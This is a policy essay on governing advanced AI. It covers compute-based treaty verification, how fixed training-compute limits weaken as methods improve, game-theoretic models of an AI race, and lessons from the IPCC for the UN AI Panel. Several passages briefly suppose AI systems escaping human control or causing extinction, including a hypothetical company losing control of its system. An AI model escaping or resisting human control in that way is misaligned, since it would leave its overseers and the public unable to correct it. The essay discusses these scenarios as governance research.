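
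| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | How many AI chips exist, where they are and who owns them | What the chips are doing |
| Data-centre power use | That a large facility exists and roughly how busy it is | Whether it is training a new model or running an old one |
| On-site inspection | Whether the equipment matches the declaration and, with enough access, what kind of work it is doing | What a finished model is capable of |
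| Developer reporting | The training code, the data and the planned amount of computation | Anything the developer left out or does not know |

A chip inventory sets an upper limit on how much training is possible. An NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, roughly 780 of them would take a month to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which Scher and colleagues would ban training. Inspectors who know how many chips a site has can calculate the largest model it could have trained since their last visit. New chips are fairly easy to count because few factories make them. Governments would have to find the chips already in use through sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence work and whistleblowers.

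Monitoring power use comes closest to air sampling, because outsiders can do some of it without permission. A large data centre uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, and the draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists thermal images among the evidence that countries may gather about one another. But companies also use large data centres to run finished models for customers, which the treaty would allow, so high power use alone doesn't prove a violation. By contrast, once the old stores are accounted for, extra CFC-11 in the air means that somebody has made it.

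Inspection and reporting reveal much more, but only if the country being checked cooperates. Under MIRI's draft, the agency that approves large training runs could also ask for copies of a model during training and halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would have countries report the size and location of their large concentrations of hardware, and leaves the rules for outside investigators to later negotiations. An AI treaty would have to allow more intrusive checks than the ozone treaty, because models can't be tested from a distance in the way that South Korea and Japan could measure China's CFC emissions from their own islands.

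### Why a fixed limit on computation weakens

All of these methods help inspectors estimate how much computation a developer has used, but they don't directly measure how dangerous the resulting model is. As training methods improve, developers can build increasingly capable models within a fixed computation limit.

If methods keep improving 2.5-fold a year, the rate that Bengio and colleagues reported, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would weaken as follows:

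| Years after the limit takes effect | Computation needed to match a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP at the start | What 10²⁴ FLOP is worth by the standards of the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 4 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10²² | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |

Training a model with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the ban began, about as much as DeepSeek-R1 took, would use four times the computation allowed. After 18 months, a developer could train an equally capable model within the limit. After five years, roughly the time between the first illegal CFC-11 emissions and their announcement, the computation needed would have fallen almost a hundredfold. A model that was just under the limit at the start would then take about 10²² FLOP, the level below which MIRI's draft requires no report.

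The rate is uncertain because it is an average of past progress and could rise if AI systems take over more of the research. At fourfold a year, a limit would weaken as much in two years as the table shows it weakening in three.

Miotti calls his thresholds imperfect proxies, and like other drafters he expects governments to keep lowering them. But each reduction brings more developers under the rules, including some far from the frontier, so keeping the treaty equally strict makes it harder to run. The agency would also need to know how fast methods were improving, and companies keep their best methods secret. The restrictions on research that MIRI proposes would be harder to monitor than limits on training, because people can develop new ideas without a data centre.

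### The missing counterpart to the gas

Monitoring of AI can most closely copy ozone monitoring in the search for large sources. Satellites can find big data centres, and inspectors can count the chips inside them. For the next few years, that may be enough to tell whether a country is training models on the scale of today's largest. Negotiators could then agree on a limit at that scale without trusting each other completely.

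The dangerous property itself is much harder to monitor. CFC-11 destroys ozone because of its chemical composition, and instruments can detect the molecule anywhere in the world. A model's abilities show only when someone tests it, and the tests can miss some of them. Those abilities can also grow after training, as users find better ways to prompt the model. Two data centres with the same chips and electricity use could produce models that differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

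There is also no shared medium, like the atmosphere, in which evidence of AI violations collects. Scientists could discover the CFC-11 emissions without knowing where to look because the gas from every source ended up in the same air. AI inspectors would have to find each facility separately, and they would have no equivalent of an air sample for estimating how many they had missed.

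## Climate as the failure and ozone as the success

People who warn about AI often cite the two precedents together, climate change to show that the world acts too late and the ozone treaty to show that it can act in time. In *After Paris*, Perlo (2025) wrote about an AI summit in Paris and recalled that the climate commitments governments made there in 2015 "have failed to avert global warming".

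The two claims don't contradict each other, because governments can be slow about one danger and quick about another. But a sceptic can cite the same pair to argue that governments will fail on AI as they have on climate, because they solve only unusually easy problems like CFCs. To use the pair fairly, a proponent needs one explanation that covers both outcomes, and evidence about how it applies to AI.

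### When restraint pays

Suppose ten countries each have to decide whether to give up a harmful activity, at a cost of 6 to each country that does. In the left-hand column below, each country that gives it up brings a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. In the right-hand column, it brings a benefit of 8 to itself and 1 to each of the others.

| What happens | Acting brings every country 1 | Acting brings the country itself 8 and each other country 1 |
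|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 0 | 0 |
| One country acts alone (its own result) | −5 | +2 |
| All ten act (result for each) | +4 | +11 |
| One country refuses while nine act (its own result) | +9 | +9 |

In the left-hand column, all ten countries gain by acting together, but each does better still by refusing. Whatever the others do, a country that acts gives up 6 and gets back 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone follows their own interest and ends up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the right-hand column, a country gains by acting whatever the others do, so all ten would act without a treaty. A treaty matters there only if some countries have less to gain than others. A country that would act anyway gets 2 on its own and 11 if the other nine join it, so it has reason to bring them in.

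### What the two treaties offered the United States

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) gives a similar explanation for the fate of the ozone and climate treaties in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*. He compares what American officials and prominent economists expected each treaty to do for the United States.

| Expected effect on the United States | Montreal Protocol (billions of 1985 dollars) | Kyoto Protocol (billions of 1990 dollars) |
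|---|---|---|
| Benefit if all members comply | 3,575 | 12 |
| Benefit if the United States acts alone | 1,373 | 0 |
| Cost | 21 | 325 |

The ozone figures come from the US Environmental Protection Agency, which forecast more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 if nobody limited CFCs. On these numbers, the United States would have gained about $65 for every dollar it spent, even if it acted alone. But acting alone would only have delayed the damage. The agency expected the ozone layer to shrink by 50 per cent by 2100 without controls, by 49 per cent if only the United States acted, and by 1.2 per cent under the treaty.

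The right-hand column of the model fits the United States better than it fits other countries. Britain exported CFCs and at first opposed strict limits, and developing countries wanted money before they would join. The treaty had to change the payoffs for these countries through its fund and trade restrictions.

Kyoto looks like the left-hand column with too few members. It set no limits for China, India or other developing countries, and in the model a treaty with five members costs each member 6 and brings it 5. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, whose estimates Sunstein uses, calculated that Kyoto would reduce warming by only 0.03 °C by 2100. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that spared developing countries. The United States expected to lose even if everyone complied, so for it Kyoto was not a prisoner's dilemma. Sunstein thinks that a better-designed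 climate treaty that included developing countries would be in the world's interest.

Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, objected that cost-benefit analysis "cannot meaningfully be applied to climate change", and that Sunstein underestimated how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion. The criticism has some merit. The two columns of figures come from different studies, and the ozone study used a fairly low discount rate, which gives distant benefits more weight. A lower rate would have made cutting greenhouse gases look better too. But Kyoto's benefits would have had to be 27 times larger just to cover its costs, and Sunstein's argument depends on what officials believed at the time, whether or not they were right.

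A more serious worry is that Sunstein has, as he says, "only two data points", and many explanations would fit two cases. His has some support beyond the two outcomes. If cutting CFCs benefited a country even when it acted alone, some countries should have cut back without waiting for a treaty, and several did. *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Orszag and Dinan, 2008) also describes how the United States pushed for limits on CFCs and resisted them on greenhouse gases, while Britain did the opposite. National interests can explain this reversal at least in part, since Britain's emissions in 1997 were already 5 per cent below their 1990 level. A theory that some governments simply care more about the environment cannot explain it. Russia accepted a target equal to its 1990 emissions after an economic collapse had cut them by 30 per cent.

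### Where AI fits

For AI, restraint means not building superintelligence, so a country that holds back gives up wealth and power. Whether it gets enough in return depends on whose superintelligence it fears.

The closest published analysis is by Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system builds a better AI system, which builds a better one still. Conitzer imagines two players who can each start such a process. Starting it brings a player a benefit of 1 and does expected damage r to both players. If the damage from two processes adds up, starting one changes a player's own result by

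1 − r

whatever the other player does. When r is above 1, starting the process hurts the player who starts it, so restraint pays alone, as it did for the United States and CFCs. When r is between ½ and 1, each player gains by going ahead but both lose if both do, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Below ½, both are better off going ahead.

The risks may not add up, though. If either every such process would end humanity or none would, and nobody knows which, a second process adds no danger. With r at 1.5, a player should hold back if the other does, but once the other has started, the player faces the same damage either way and might as well take the benefit. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark. He suspects that AI falls somewhere between the two versions.

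| What a country believes about superintelligence | When restraint pays | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Its own would endanger it, on top of any danger from a rival's | Even alone | Ozone, for the United States |
| Any would endanger everyone, and a second would add nothing | Only if the rival also holds back | Neither |
| Only a rival's would endanger it | Only as the price of a binding deal | Climate |

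Whether ozone or climate is the better precedent therefore depends on whether both countries agree about the risk. If one country fears its own AI system and the other fears only its rival's, the first stops development while the second continues.

Scher and colleagues start from the most alarming view, the claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. A government that believed this would have every reason to want nobody to build it, but would gain nothing by stopping while a rival continued. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman similarly call the race a trust dilemma, with two stable outcomes, one where both countries cooperate and one where both race. This is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, because neither country wants to cheat if it is sure the other will cooperate.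 Because each country needs that assurance, inspection is more important than it was for CFCs.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad losing control has to look before a country gains by pausing. A safe victory is worth 1 in their model and losing control costs C. If a country that races wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. For two evenly matched enemies, where the loser gets nothing and both know fairly well what building superintelligence would take, their formulas give these thresholds:

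| Cost of losing control (C) | What each country should do |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Pause if the other pauses, race if it races |
| Above about 8.9 | Pause whatever the other does |

If the countries are less sure what it would take, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

In this model, a country that pauses can still win. With these numbers it has an 18 per cent chance against a rival that races, and pausing helps because a careful winner might replace a reckless one. A country should therefore pause on its own if extinction is more than nine times as bad as victory is good, which it surely is. But under most proposals for a ban on superintelligence, pausing means dropping out altogether. The bottom row would then disappear, and a country would gain by pausing only if its rival paused too.

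Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited but growing. They cite opinion polls, open letters from researchers, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. This evidence shows that more people worry about AI, but the model depends on whether governments fear their own systems or only their rivals', and general polls about AI don't measure that difference. Unfortunately, the paper leaves the case of countries with different beliefs to future work, though countries may in fact have different beliefs.

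### Climate policy's mixed record

The description of climate as a failure also needs qualifying, because projected warming has fallen. In its 2025 *Emissions Gap Report*, the UN Environment Programme estimated that existing policies would lead to about 2.8 °C of warming this century, compared with 3 to 3.5 °C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Warming of 2.8 °C would still be dangerous and well above the agreement's target. Emissions are still rising, and 2024 was the first full year more than 1.5 °C warmer than pre-industrial times.

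Even Kyoto did better than its critics expected. Sunstein looked at emissions in 2003 and thought most of the 15 countries then in the European Union would probably miss their targets. Together they cut emissions by more than the 8 per cent they had promised, partly because of the 2008 recession.

Much of the improvement since then has come from cheaper clean energy. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by a climate practitioner who had spent a summer reading about AI, reports that China makes over 80 per cent of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined. According to the essay, this build-out is much of the reason researchers have dropped some of their worst warming scenarios. This is consistent with the ten-country model, in which every country in the left-hand column would act without a treaty if the cost of restraint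 fell from 6 to less than 1.

The practitioner draws several lessons for AI safety workers. Climate campaigners dismissed China as a wrecker, and were mostly wrong. They also treated adaptation, or preparing for the warming that would come anyway, as surrender. Al Gore called faith in it "a kind of laziness" in 1992 and had changed his mind by 2008, but by then poor countries had lost years of preparation. The equivalent for AI would be to make societies better able to withstand misuse and accidents while others try to prevent them.

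The lesson about China is weaker than it looks. China helped the climate by building an industry that it could profit from, whereas a pause on superintelligence would require it to give one up. Solar panels show that a rival can help when doing so serves its interests, as Sunstein's account would predict, but on AI China's interests could favor racing.

The practitioner also notes that AI might be easier to manage than climate change, because it involves a handful of leading companies and perhaps a dozen or two countries that matter, rather than billions of emitters. But restraint is much harder to argue for with AI than with fossil fuels, because people claim that AI will bring benefits such as a cure for cancer.

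*Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence*, an article in Resources by an energy policy researcher, calls AI "climate change on steroids" because its danger is also global and perhaps irreversible but could arrive within years. It borrows the economist Martin Weitzman's argument that even a small chance of catastrophe can justify strong policies. The article gives less reason to hope that governments will adopt such policies, since economists have recommended a price on carbon for decades and the United States still has no national one. If that is typical, people who warn about AI can't assume that governments will adopt a good policy once someone has designed it.

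### Cases the pair leaves out

One failure and one success look like a balanced sample, but several kinds of case are missing from it.

Some treaties have failed because a member broke them. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. The campaign for AI red lines cites the convention as a success, but it is an uncomfortable precedent for AI because laboratories can do permitted and forbidden work with similar equipment, and the convention had no inspectors.

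Other agreements worked for a while and then lapsed. In 1922 five naval powers, including the United States, Britain and Japan, agreed to limit their battleships. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. So rivals restrained an important military technology for more than a decade, which is longer than many AI researchers expect to need. The treaty did not prevent the war that followed.

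Warnings that experts later revised are missing too, including one about the ozone layer. In August 1971 the American chemist Harold Johnston calculated in *Science* that nitrogen oxides from a planned fleet of 500 supersonic airliners could destroy about half of the ozone layer. In the late 1970s new laboratory measurements reduced the estimated effect to almost nothing, and in some models ozone increased slightly. By the early 1980s the models were predicting a loss again. The prediction was never tested, because airlines never bought the fleet. Congress had already stopped funding the American aircraft in March 1971, largely because of cost and noise.

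Johnston was right that nitrogen oxides destroy ozone, and his work prepared the way for Molina and Rowland's. But in 1978 his warning seemed badly exaggerated, which gave people a recent reason to doubt scientists' warnings about the atmosphere. A proponent who cites only CFCs and carbon dioxide has picked two warnings that held up.

Proponents can reply that one successful treaty is enough to show that a treaty can succeed, however many others failed. This is a good defence of the ozone example but not of the climate one, because "the world acts too late" is a claim about what usually happens, which a single case can't establish.

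Sunstein's figures also show a limit to this defence. If restricting CFCs would have benefited the United States even had it acted alone, then the Montreal Protocol proves only that great powers can cooperate when the most important one already wants to act and is willing to help bring in the others. It doesn't prove that they can cooperate when each would gain by cheating. The first kind of cooperation would be enough for AI if Washington and Beijing each came to fear their own systems. Until then, the naval treaties may be the closer precedent, since they at least bound rivals who wanted the weapons.

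### Whether AI needs a crisis first

Many agreements have come only after a disaster. Governments signed conventions on nuclear accidents within months of the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, and the United States and the Soviet Union set up their emergency hotline after the Cuban missile crisis. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the think tank Chatham House, argues that agreement on AI may also come only after a crisis. It attributes the deadlock to governments' interests rather than a lack of foresight: the United States doesn't want to restrain its own industry, China won't let outsiders examine its models, and smaller countries want access to the technology more than they want rules. A crisis could make inaction worse for them than cooperation.

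Wilkinson and colleagues think that only some crises lead to lasting international cooperation. After the financial crash of 2008, governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter rules for banks. The crash had hurt all the major economies at once, regulators understood how it had spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the power to respond. The COVID-19 pandemic was far deadlier, with an estimated 19 to 36 million excess deaths, but it produced few lasting international institutions or rules. Countries argued over its origin, distrusted experts and competed for vaccines. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare now by drafting treaties that they could sign quickly and giving AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies.

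The 2026 climate essay is more doubtful and lists overestimating the effect of crises among the climate movement's mistakes. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and the floods in Pakistan in 2022 did not lead to action in proportion to the problem, and the essay predicts the same for the European heatwaves of summer 2026. Following the writer Roman Krznaric, it argues that rapid change needs a crisis, a popular movement and ready ideas at the same time, and that AI safety has the ideas but lacks the movement. Its AI example of a crisis with little effect is a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. Many people took the incident as a warning about autonomous systems, but the shock faded once others pointed out that it had been a test with the safeguards off.

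The disagreement is smaller than it first appears, since Wilkinson and colleagues also count climate change among the crises that failed to produce adequate action. Their case that a crisis is necessary is weaker than their case for preparation. Their best example of a treaty prepared in advance is the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which limits hydrofluorocarbons, coolants that warm the climate. American officials had a draft ready years before other countries would accept it, and no disaster forced the agreement through. However much the ozone hole influenced the delegates in Montreal, it was a crisis unusually likely to produce cooperation, because it alarmed every country and gave none of them an enemy to blame.

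An AI crisis might well involve a hostile country. If an American company lost control of its own system, the US government would have a reason to fear American superintelligence, and restraint might become worthwhile for the US even if no other country joined it. If Chinese hackers used AI to shut down American banks, the government would learn to fear Chinese superintelligence, and would probably want to build its own faster.

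## The IPCC as a model for an AI panel

A government may fear its own AI systems or only its rivals', depending partly on whose evidence it believes. Some AI risk proponents therefore want governments to rely on a shared panel of experts, as they do for climate change. The United Nations has since set up an AI panel with much the same purpose as the IPCC, but governments designed it very differently.

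### From outline to approved summary

The IPCC's authors work without pay and report how certain each finding is. Under the rules in IPCC (2013), a report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. The governments of all member countries then meet in a plenary to decide whether to go ahead, what the report will cover, when it is due and how much it may cost.

Governments and observer organisations nominate IPCC authors. A bureau elected by the governments selects from the nominees and can also pick experts nobody nominated. Each team should include a range of views and regions, and normally at least two people from developing countries.

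Other experts review the first draft, usually for eight weeks. Governments and experts then review a second draft for at least eight weeks. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who cannot also be its authors. Governments also send written comments on the final draft of the summary for policymakers, the short document that most officials and journalists read.

The last stage is a meeting at which governments endorse the report. How closely they examine the text depends on which part it is.

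| Term | What governments do | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Discuss and agree on every line | Summaries for policymakers |
| Adoption | Endorse the text section by section | The longer part of the synthesis report |
| Acceptance | Agree that the whole is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without debating each line | The full chapters |

The lead authors advise at the approval session to keep the summary consistent with their chapters, but governments can still fight over emphasis. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) describes how small island states press for stronger language about the risks, while oil producers want more about uncertainty. Rich countries prefer to stress future emissions, most of which will come from developing countries, and developing countries prefer to stress past ones. Each side can usually point to something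 true. A British diplomat recalled that the 1990 session ended a day late, at four in the morning, with delegates shouting at each other around the podium.

### Why governments wanted a say in the text

The IPCC grew out of a disagreement inside the American government. In 1985 an international group of scientists meeting in Villach, Austria, concluded that the first half of the 21st century would bring more warming than people had ever experienced. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, had just overseen the Vienna Convention on ozone and wanted a climate treaty next. He wrote to the US Secretary of State to ask for action.

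According to Agrawala, American agencies could not agree on a reply. The Department of Energy objected that the Villach report was "not prepared by government officials". The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department were open to a treaty but wanted governments to help settle the science first, and the White House thought the evidence inconclusive. They compromised by proposing that governments assess the science together, which gave opponents of a treaty more time and supporters a process that might lead to one. WMO and UNEP set up the IPCC in 1988.

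A simpler body, the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, already existed when the IPCC was founded. WMO, UNEP and the International Council of Scientific Unions had appointed six distinguished experts to it in 1986. It had no money, no clear mandate and no duty to report to governments, most of which knew little about its work. It last met in 1990.

The IPCC gave governments a reason to pay attention to climate change. Only 14 countries from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, attended its first plenary, but 98 such countries attended in 1995. Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the negotiations for the 1992 climate convention, told Agrawala that the convention would "definitely not" have been possible without the IPCC. But the convention did not oblige any country to cut emissions. The IPCC's early record is therefore good evidence that such a panel can bring countries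 into negotiations, but much weaker evidence that they will then accept costly limits.

### The deadlock over the next report

An IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. In the current cycle, the seventh, governments have argued for nearly three years about when the reports should appear.

Under the Paris Agreement, countries periodically take stock of their collective progress, and the next stocktake ends in late 2028. Many governments want all three main IPCC reports, on climate science, impacts and ways to cut emissions, to be ready for it. Others want some of the reports to come later, and India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal. The case for a slower schedule, as Bomzan (2026) gives it in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, is that the IPCC chose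 its authors only in August 2025, so they have less than three years before the technical phase of the stocktake closes in June 2028.

Governments meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 narrowed seven possible timetables to four. The fastest would deliver the last report in September 2028 and the slowest in July 2029, only ten months later. The governments still could not agree, for the sixth meeting in a row (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026). Varadhan (2026) warned in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal* that countries might have to plan their next steps without consensus on questions such as how far warming can be reversed.

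The meeting also failed to produce a budget, without which the IPCC's secretariat is not allowed to spend the money it already has. In December governments agreed online to a partial budget for 2027 and put off the timetable again. In a second Carbon Brief *Q&A* (2026), a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten African countries managed to take part. Drafting continues, but the dispute shows that the IPCC's consensus rule, which gives every government a stake in the reports, also lets a few governments delay them.

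### The 2023 proposal

Two weeks before the AI summit at Bletchley Park, Suleyman and Schmidt (2023) argued in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* that lawmakers did not know enough about AI to regulate it, and that an independent body should tell them what existing systems could do and what was coming. Eight days later, they and five others, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a fuller plan, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023). It called for regular assessments by experts from around the world, but the panel would have no power to make policy or regulate.

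The proposed AI panel would borrow the IPCC's regular assessments and its separation from policymaking, but would differ in much else. The IPCC covers the science of climate change, its impacts and the possible responses, while the AI panel would deal only with safety and security. It would estimate when AI might reach particular milestones, and help to produce measurements where none existed. It would also promise to protect companies' secrets, because businesses do much of the most advanced work and publish only some of it.

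The largest change was to the role of governments, which run the IPCC, choose its leaders and approve its summaries. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted researchers in charge "rather than political appointees or diplomats", and wrote as if the IPCC already worked that way. An expert body independent of governments would resemble the forgotten advisory group of 1986 more than the IPCC. Suleyman and colleagues seem to have seen this danger, since they listed long-term funding and broad international support among the problems still to solve.

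Amodei and Suleyman both ran AI companies when they proposed the panel, which would assess their own products. Its independence from industry is therefore at least as important as its independence from governments.

An earlier paper, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), suggested an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI that would be closer to the IPCC. Ho and colleagues expected the commission to struggle because there was little research on advanced AI to assess and because governments might politicise its work.

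### The panels that now exist

Governments at Bletchley Park asked for a scientific assessment, which became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio has chaired it from the start. An interim version appeared in May 2024. The first full report, by 96 experts, followed in January 2025, and the second in February 2026. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated advisers for the first full report. The advisers could comment on drafts, but the writers had the final say.

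The UN AI Panel's 40 members come from 37 countries and serve in a personal capacity. They published their *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, a few days before the Global Dialogue in Geneva, and United Nations (2026) announced that the first comprehensive report would follow in 2027. The *Preliminary Report* is meant to be the first in a series of annual reports, and the next is due in time for a second dialogue in New York in May 2027.

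| | IPCC | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Six to seven years for a full cycle | A report every year, with shorter briefs in between |
| Control of the text | Governments approve the summary line by line | Members decide, by "broad consensus" |
| Independence | Governments set the outline, timetable and budget | Members take no instructions from governments, companies or the UN |
| Industry ties | Companies lobby through reviews and as observers | Four of the 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies |
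| Rules of procedure | Governments adopt detailed written rules | The founding resolution did not specify how to set them |

Governments argued over the AI panel's independence when they created it. According to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and to have more say in nominating experts, but rich countries refused. Tony Oweke, who wrote the article, negotiated for the developing countries, so his account comes from the side that lost. But the IPCC's history supports his worry. Brazil and Mexico distrusted the IPCC's first assessment because they had played little part in it, and they helped move the climate treaty talks to the UN General Assembly.

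Nearly everyone at the talks wanted to keep technology companies from influencing the panel. Oweke doubts that this is possible when a tenth of the members work for those companies. But excluding industry would deprive the panel of company researchers' unpublished knowledge of the newest systems. A strict conflict-of-interest rule would probably do more good than a ban, but the panel's founding resolution contains no detailed rule.

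The lack of rules is less alarming than it looks in the table. The IPCC's first assessment, which helped to bring about the 1992 convention, had no formal rules on who should review it or what authors should do with the comments. Agrawala describes a process that relied on scientific custom and trust. Governments adopted formal rules in 1993, after the fossil fuel lobby had begun to attack the reports. The UN AI Panel has less time to work informally, because the AI industry already has a great deal of money at stake and the panel drew criticism before its second report.

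### Research that goes out of date

An assessment is useful only if its findings are still true when it comes out. The warming effect of carbon dioxide does not change while governments debate a sentence about it, so the IPCC can afford to be slow. Measurements of AI age much faster. The UN AI Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. If the length doubles every d months, then after t months it will have grown by a factor of

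2^(t/d)

The table applies this to the IPCC's timetable.

| Time that passes | Growth if the length doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 months (two IPCC review rounds) | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 6 years (a full IPCC cycle) | About 1,200 times | About 260,000 times |

The top row is enough to rule out copying the IPCC's procedure, because a figure about the best systems would become badly outdated during review alone. The bottom row is not a reliable forecast, since the trend covers one kind of task and may not last.

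Even the faster AI assessments have had trouble keeping up with new developments. The first International AI Safety Report was finished on 5 December 2024. Before it came out the following month, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had done far better than earlier ones on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning, and Bengio had to add a note. By October 2025 his team had started publishing short updates because a yearly report was too slow.

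Other findings stay current for longer. The UN AI Panel found, for example, that computing power is concentrated and that no reliable method exists for keeping highly autonomous systems under control. Either situation could change, but probably not within a few months. A panel that reports yearly can usefully assess questions like these and cover the latest test scores in its shorter briefs.

An AI panel would also have no settled literature to assess on some questions. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts to examine how researchers might estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Engineers do this for nuclear reactors by listing the ways parts can fail, giving each failure a probability and combining the probabilities. This works when they can identify most of the failures in advance. General-purpose AI can fail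 in far more ways, many of which nobody has thought of, and researchers do not agree on which methods are the state of the art.

The IPCC has faced a milder form of this difficulty. Its early reports on the physical science were very influential, but those on impacts and responses were much less so, because the uncertainties were larger and many conclusions depended on values. In 1995 governments refused to approve a report on the economics of climate change after critics attacked a calculation that valued a life in rich countries at $1.5 million and one in developing countries at $150,000. An AI panel has no equivalent of the physical science to build its reputation on. Governments mostly want to know things like how likely a catastrophe is and what would prevent one, which are closer to the subjects on which the IPCC did worst.

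The UN AI Panel, whose job is to supply evidence, admits a further limit that it calls an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they act, but by the time it exists, acting may be too late. The panel can still help governments make better decisions by showing them what is uncertain and how quickly that might change. But an assessment cannot determine how much risk they should accept while they wait. They need a separate rule for that, such as the automatic restrictions that Bengio and colleagues proposed.

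### Whether consensus makes a panel too cautious

Requiring everyone to agree on a sentence often makes it milder. Agrawala writes that IPCC summaries often state only the least that all governments can accept, "written in carefully hedged language". Limits in the scientific literature can have a similar effect. In 2007 the IPCC's range for future sea-level rise left out possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because researchers could not yet estimate them. People who fear a sudden catastrophe from AI have reason to worry about similar omissions by an AI panel, since the outcomes they fear most are the ones experts find hardest to quantify.

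Agrawala still prefers hedged statements to bold ones that scientists can't defend. In 1987 a workshop at Bellagio, in Italy, proposed that policymakers limit warming to 0.1 °C per decade, although nobody had a good scientific basis for a single worldwide threshold. The proposal had less influence than the IPCC's more cautious reports. In 1995 the IPCC concluded that the evidence suggested a "discernible" human influence on the climate. Although the wording was mild, the chief American negotiator used it to argue for a binding treaty, and it carried weight because even reluctant governments had agreed to it.

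Both effects are weaker in the UN AI Panel. Its members do not have to endorse every point, so no single member can veto a sentence, and its preliminary report warns plainly that the gap between AI's abilities and the means of managing its risks may lead to catastrophe. But no government has agreed to that warning, so any government can ignore it without contradicting itself. Agrawala suggested a middle course for the IPCC, in which a large majority of governments could approve a summary. An AI panel could try the same for a few pages of main findings, provided governments could not delay the rest of the report.

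The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, an article from an American free-market group, makes the opposite complaint. It cites critics who think that the IPCC exaggerates the dangers, plays down uncertainty and pressures scientists to conform. A panel might be too timid on one subject and too alarming on another, but its reports can't be both in general. The extract the institute published gives no example of an exaggerated finding. Its claim about conformity is harder to dismiss, because people who share a mistaken assumption will not notice it by reviewing each other's work. An AI panel can reduce that risk by reporting disagreements alongside the consensus, as the UN AI Panel's mandate requires.

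### One authoritative voice

The institute's main fear is that a panel set up to give advice might gain the power to approve advanced AI models before companies could sell them. It pointed out that companies at Bletchley Park had already agreed to let governments test their models before release.

In almost forty years, the IPCC has not gained the authority to approve power stations or set emissions limits, and it avoids even recommending policies. Suleyman and colleagues also ruled out regulatory powers for their panel. Governments may well decide to license AI models, but they could do so without a scientific panel, so the institute would need to object to licensing rather than to the panel.

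A panel can also dominate a debate without formal power. Agrawala, who is far friendlier to the IPCC, observes that environmental groups stopped writing their own climate assessments once it was established and cited its reports instead. In a field as unsettled as AI, a single official account could discourage people from looking for mistakes in it. For now there are two international assessments, which is some protection, although Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other.

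The institute also complains that governments can fill the IPCC's author teams with scientists who share their views. This is an argument for a more independent panel, and the UN AI Panel's design partly addresses this concern.

### Developers' responsibility in the UN report

Eryk Salvaggio, a writer on technology, thinks the UN AI Panel's attempt at neutrality has produced a political document. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) compares the panel's definition of AI with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives", but it dropped those words in 2023. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 at least describes AI systems as designed. The panel writes of machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither objectives nor the people who build the systems. Salvaggio expects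 governments to copy this wording into policies that overlook the companies responsible.

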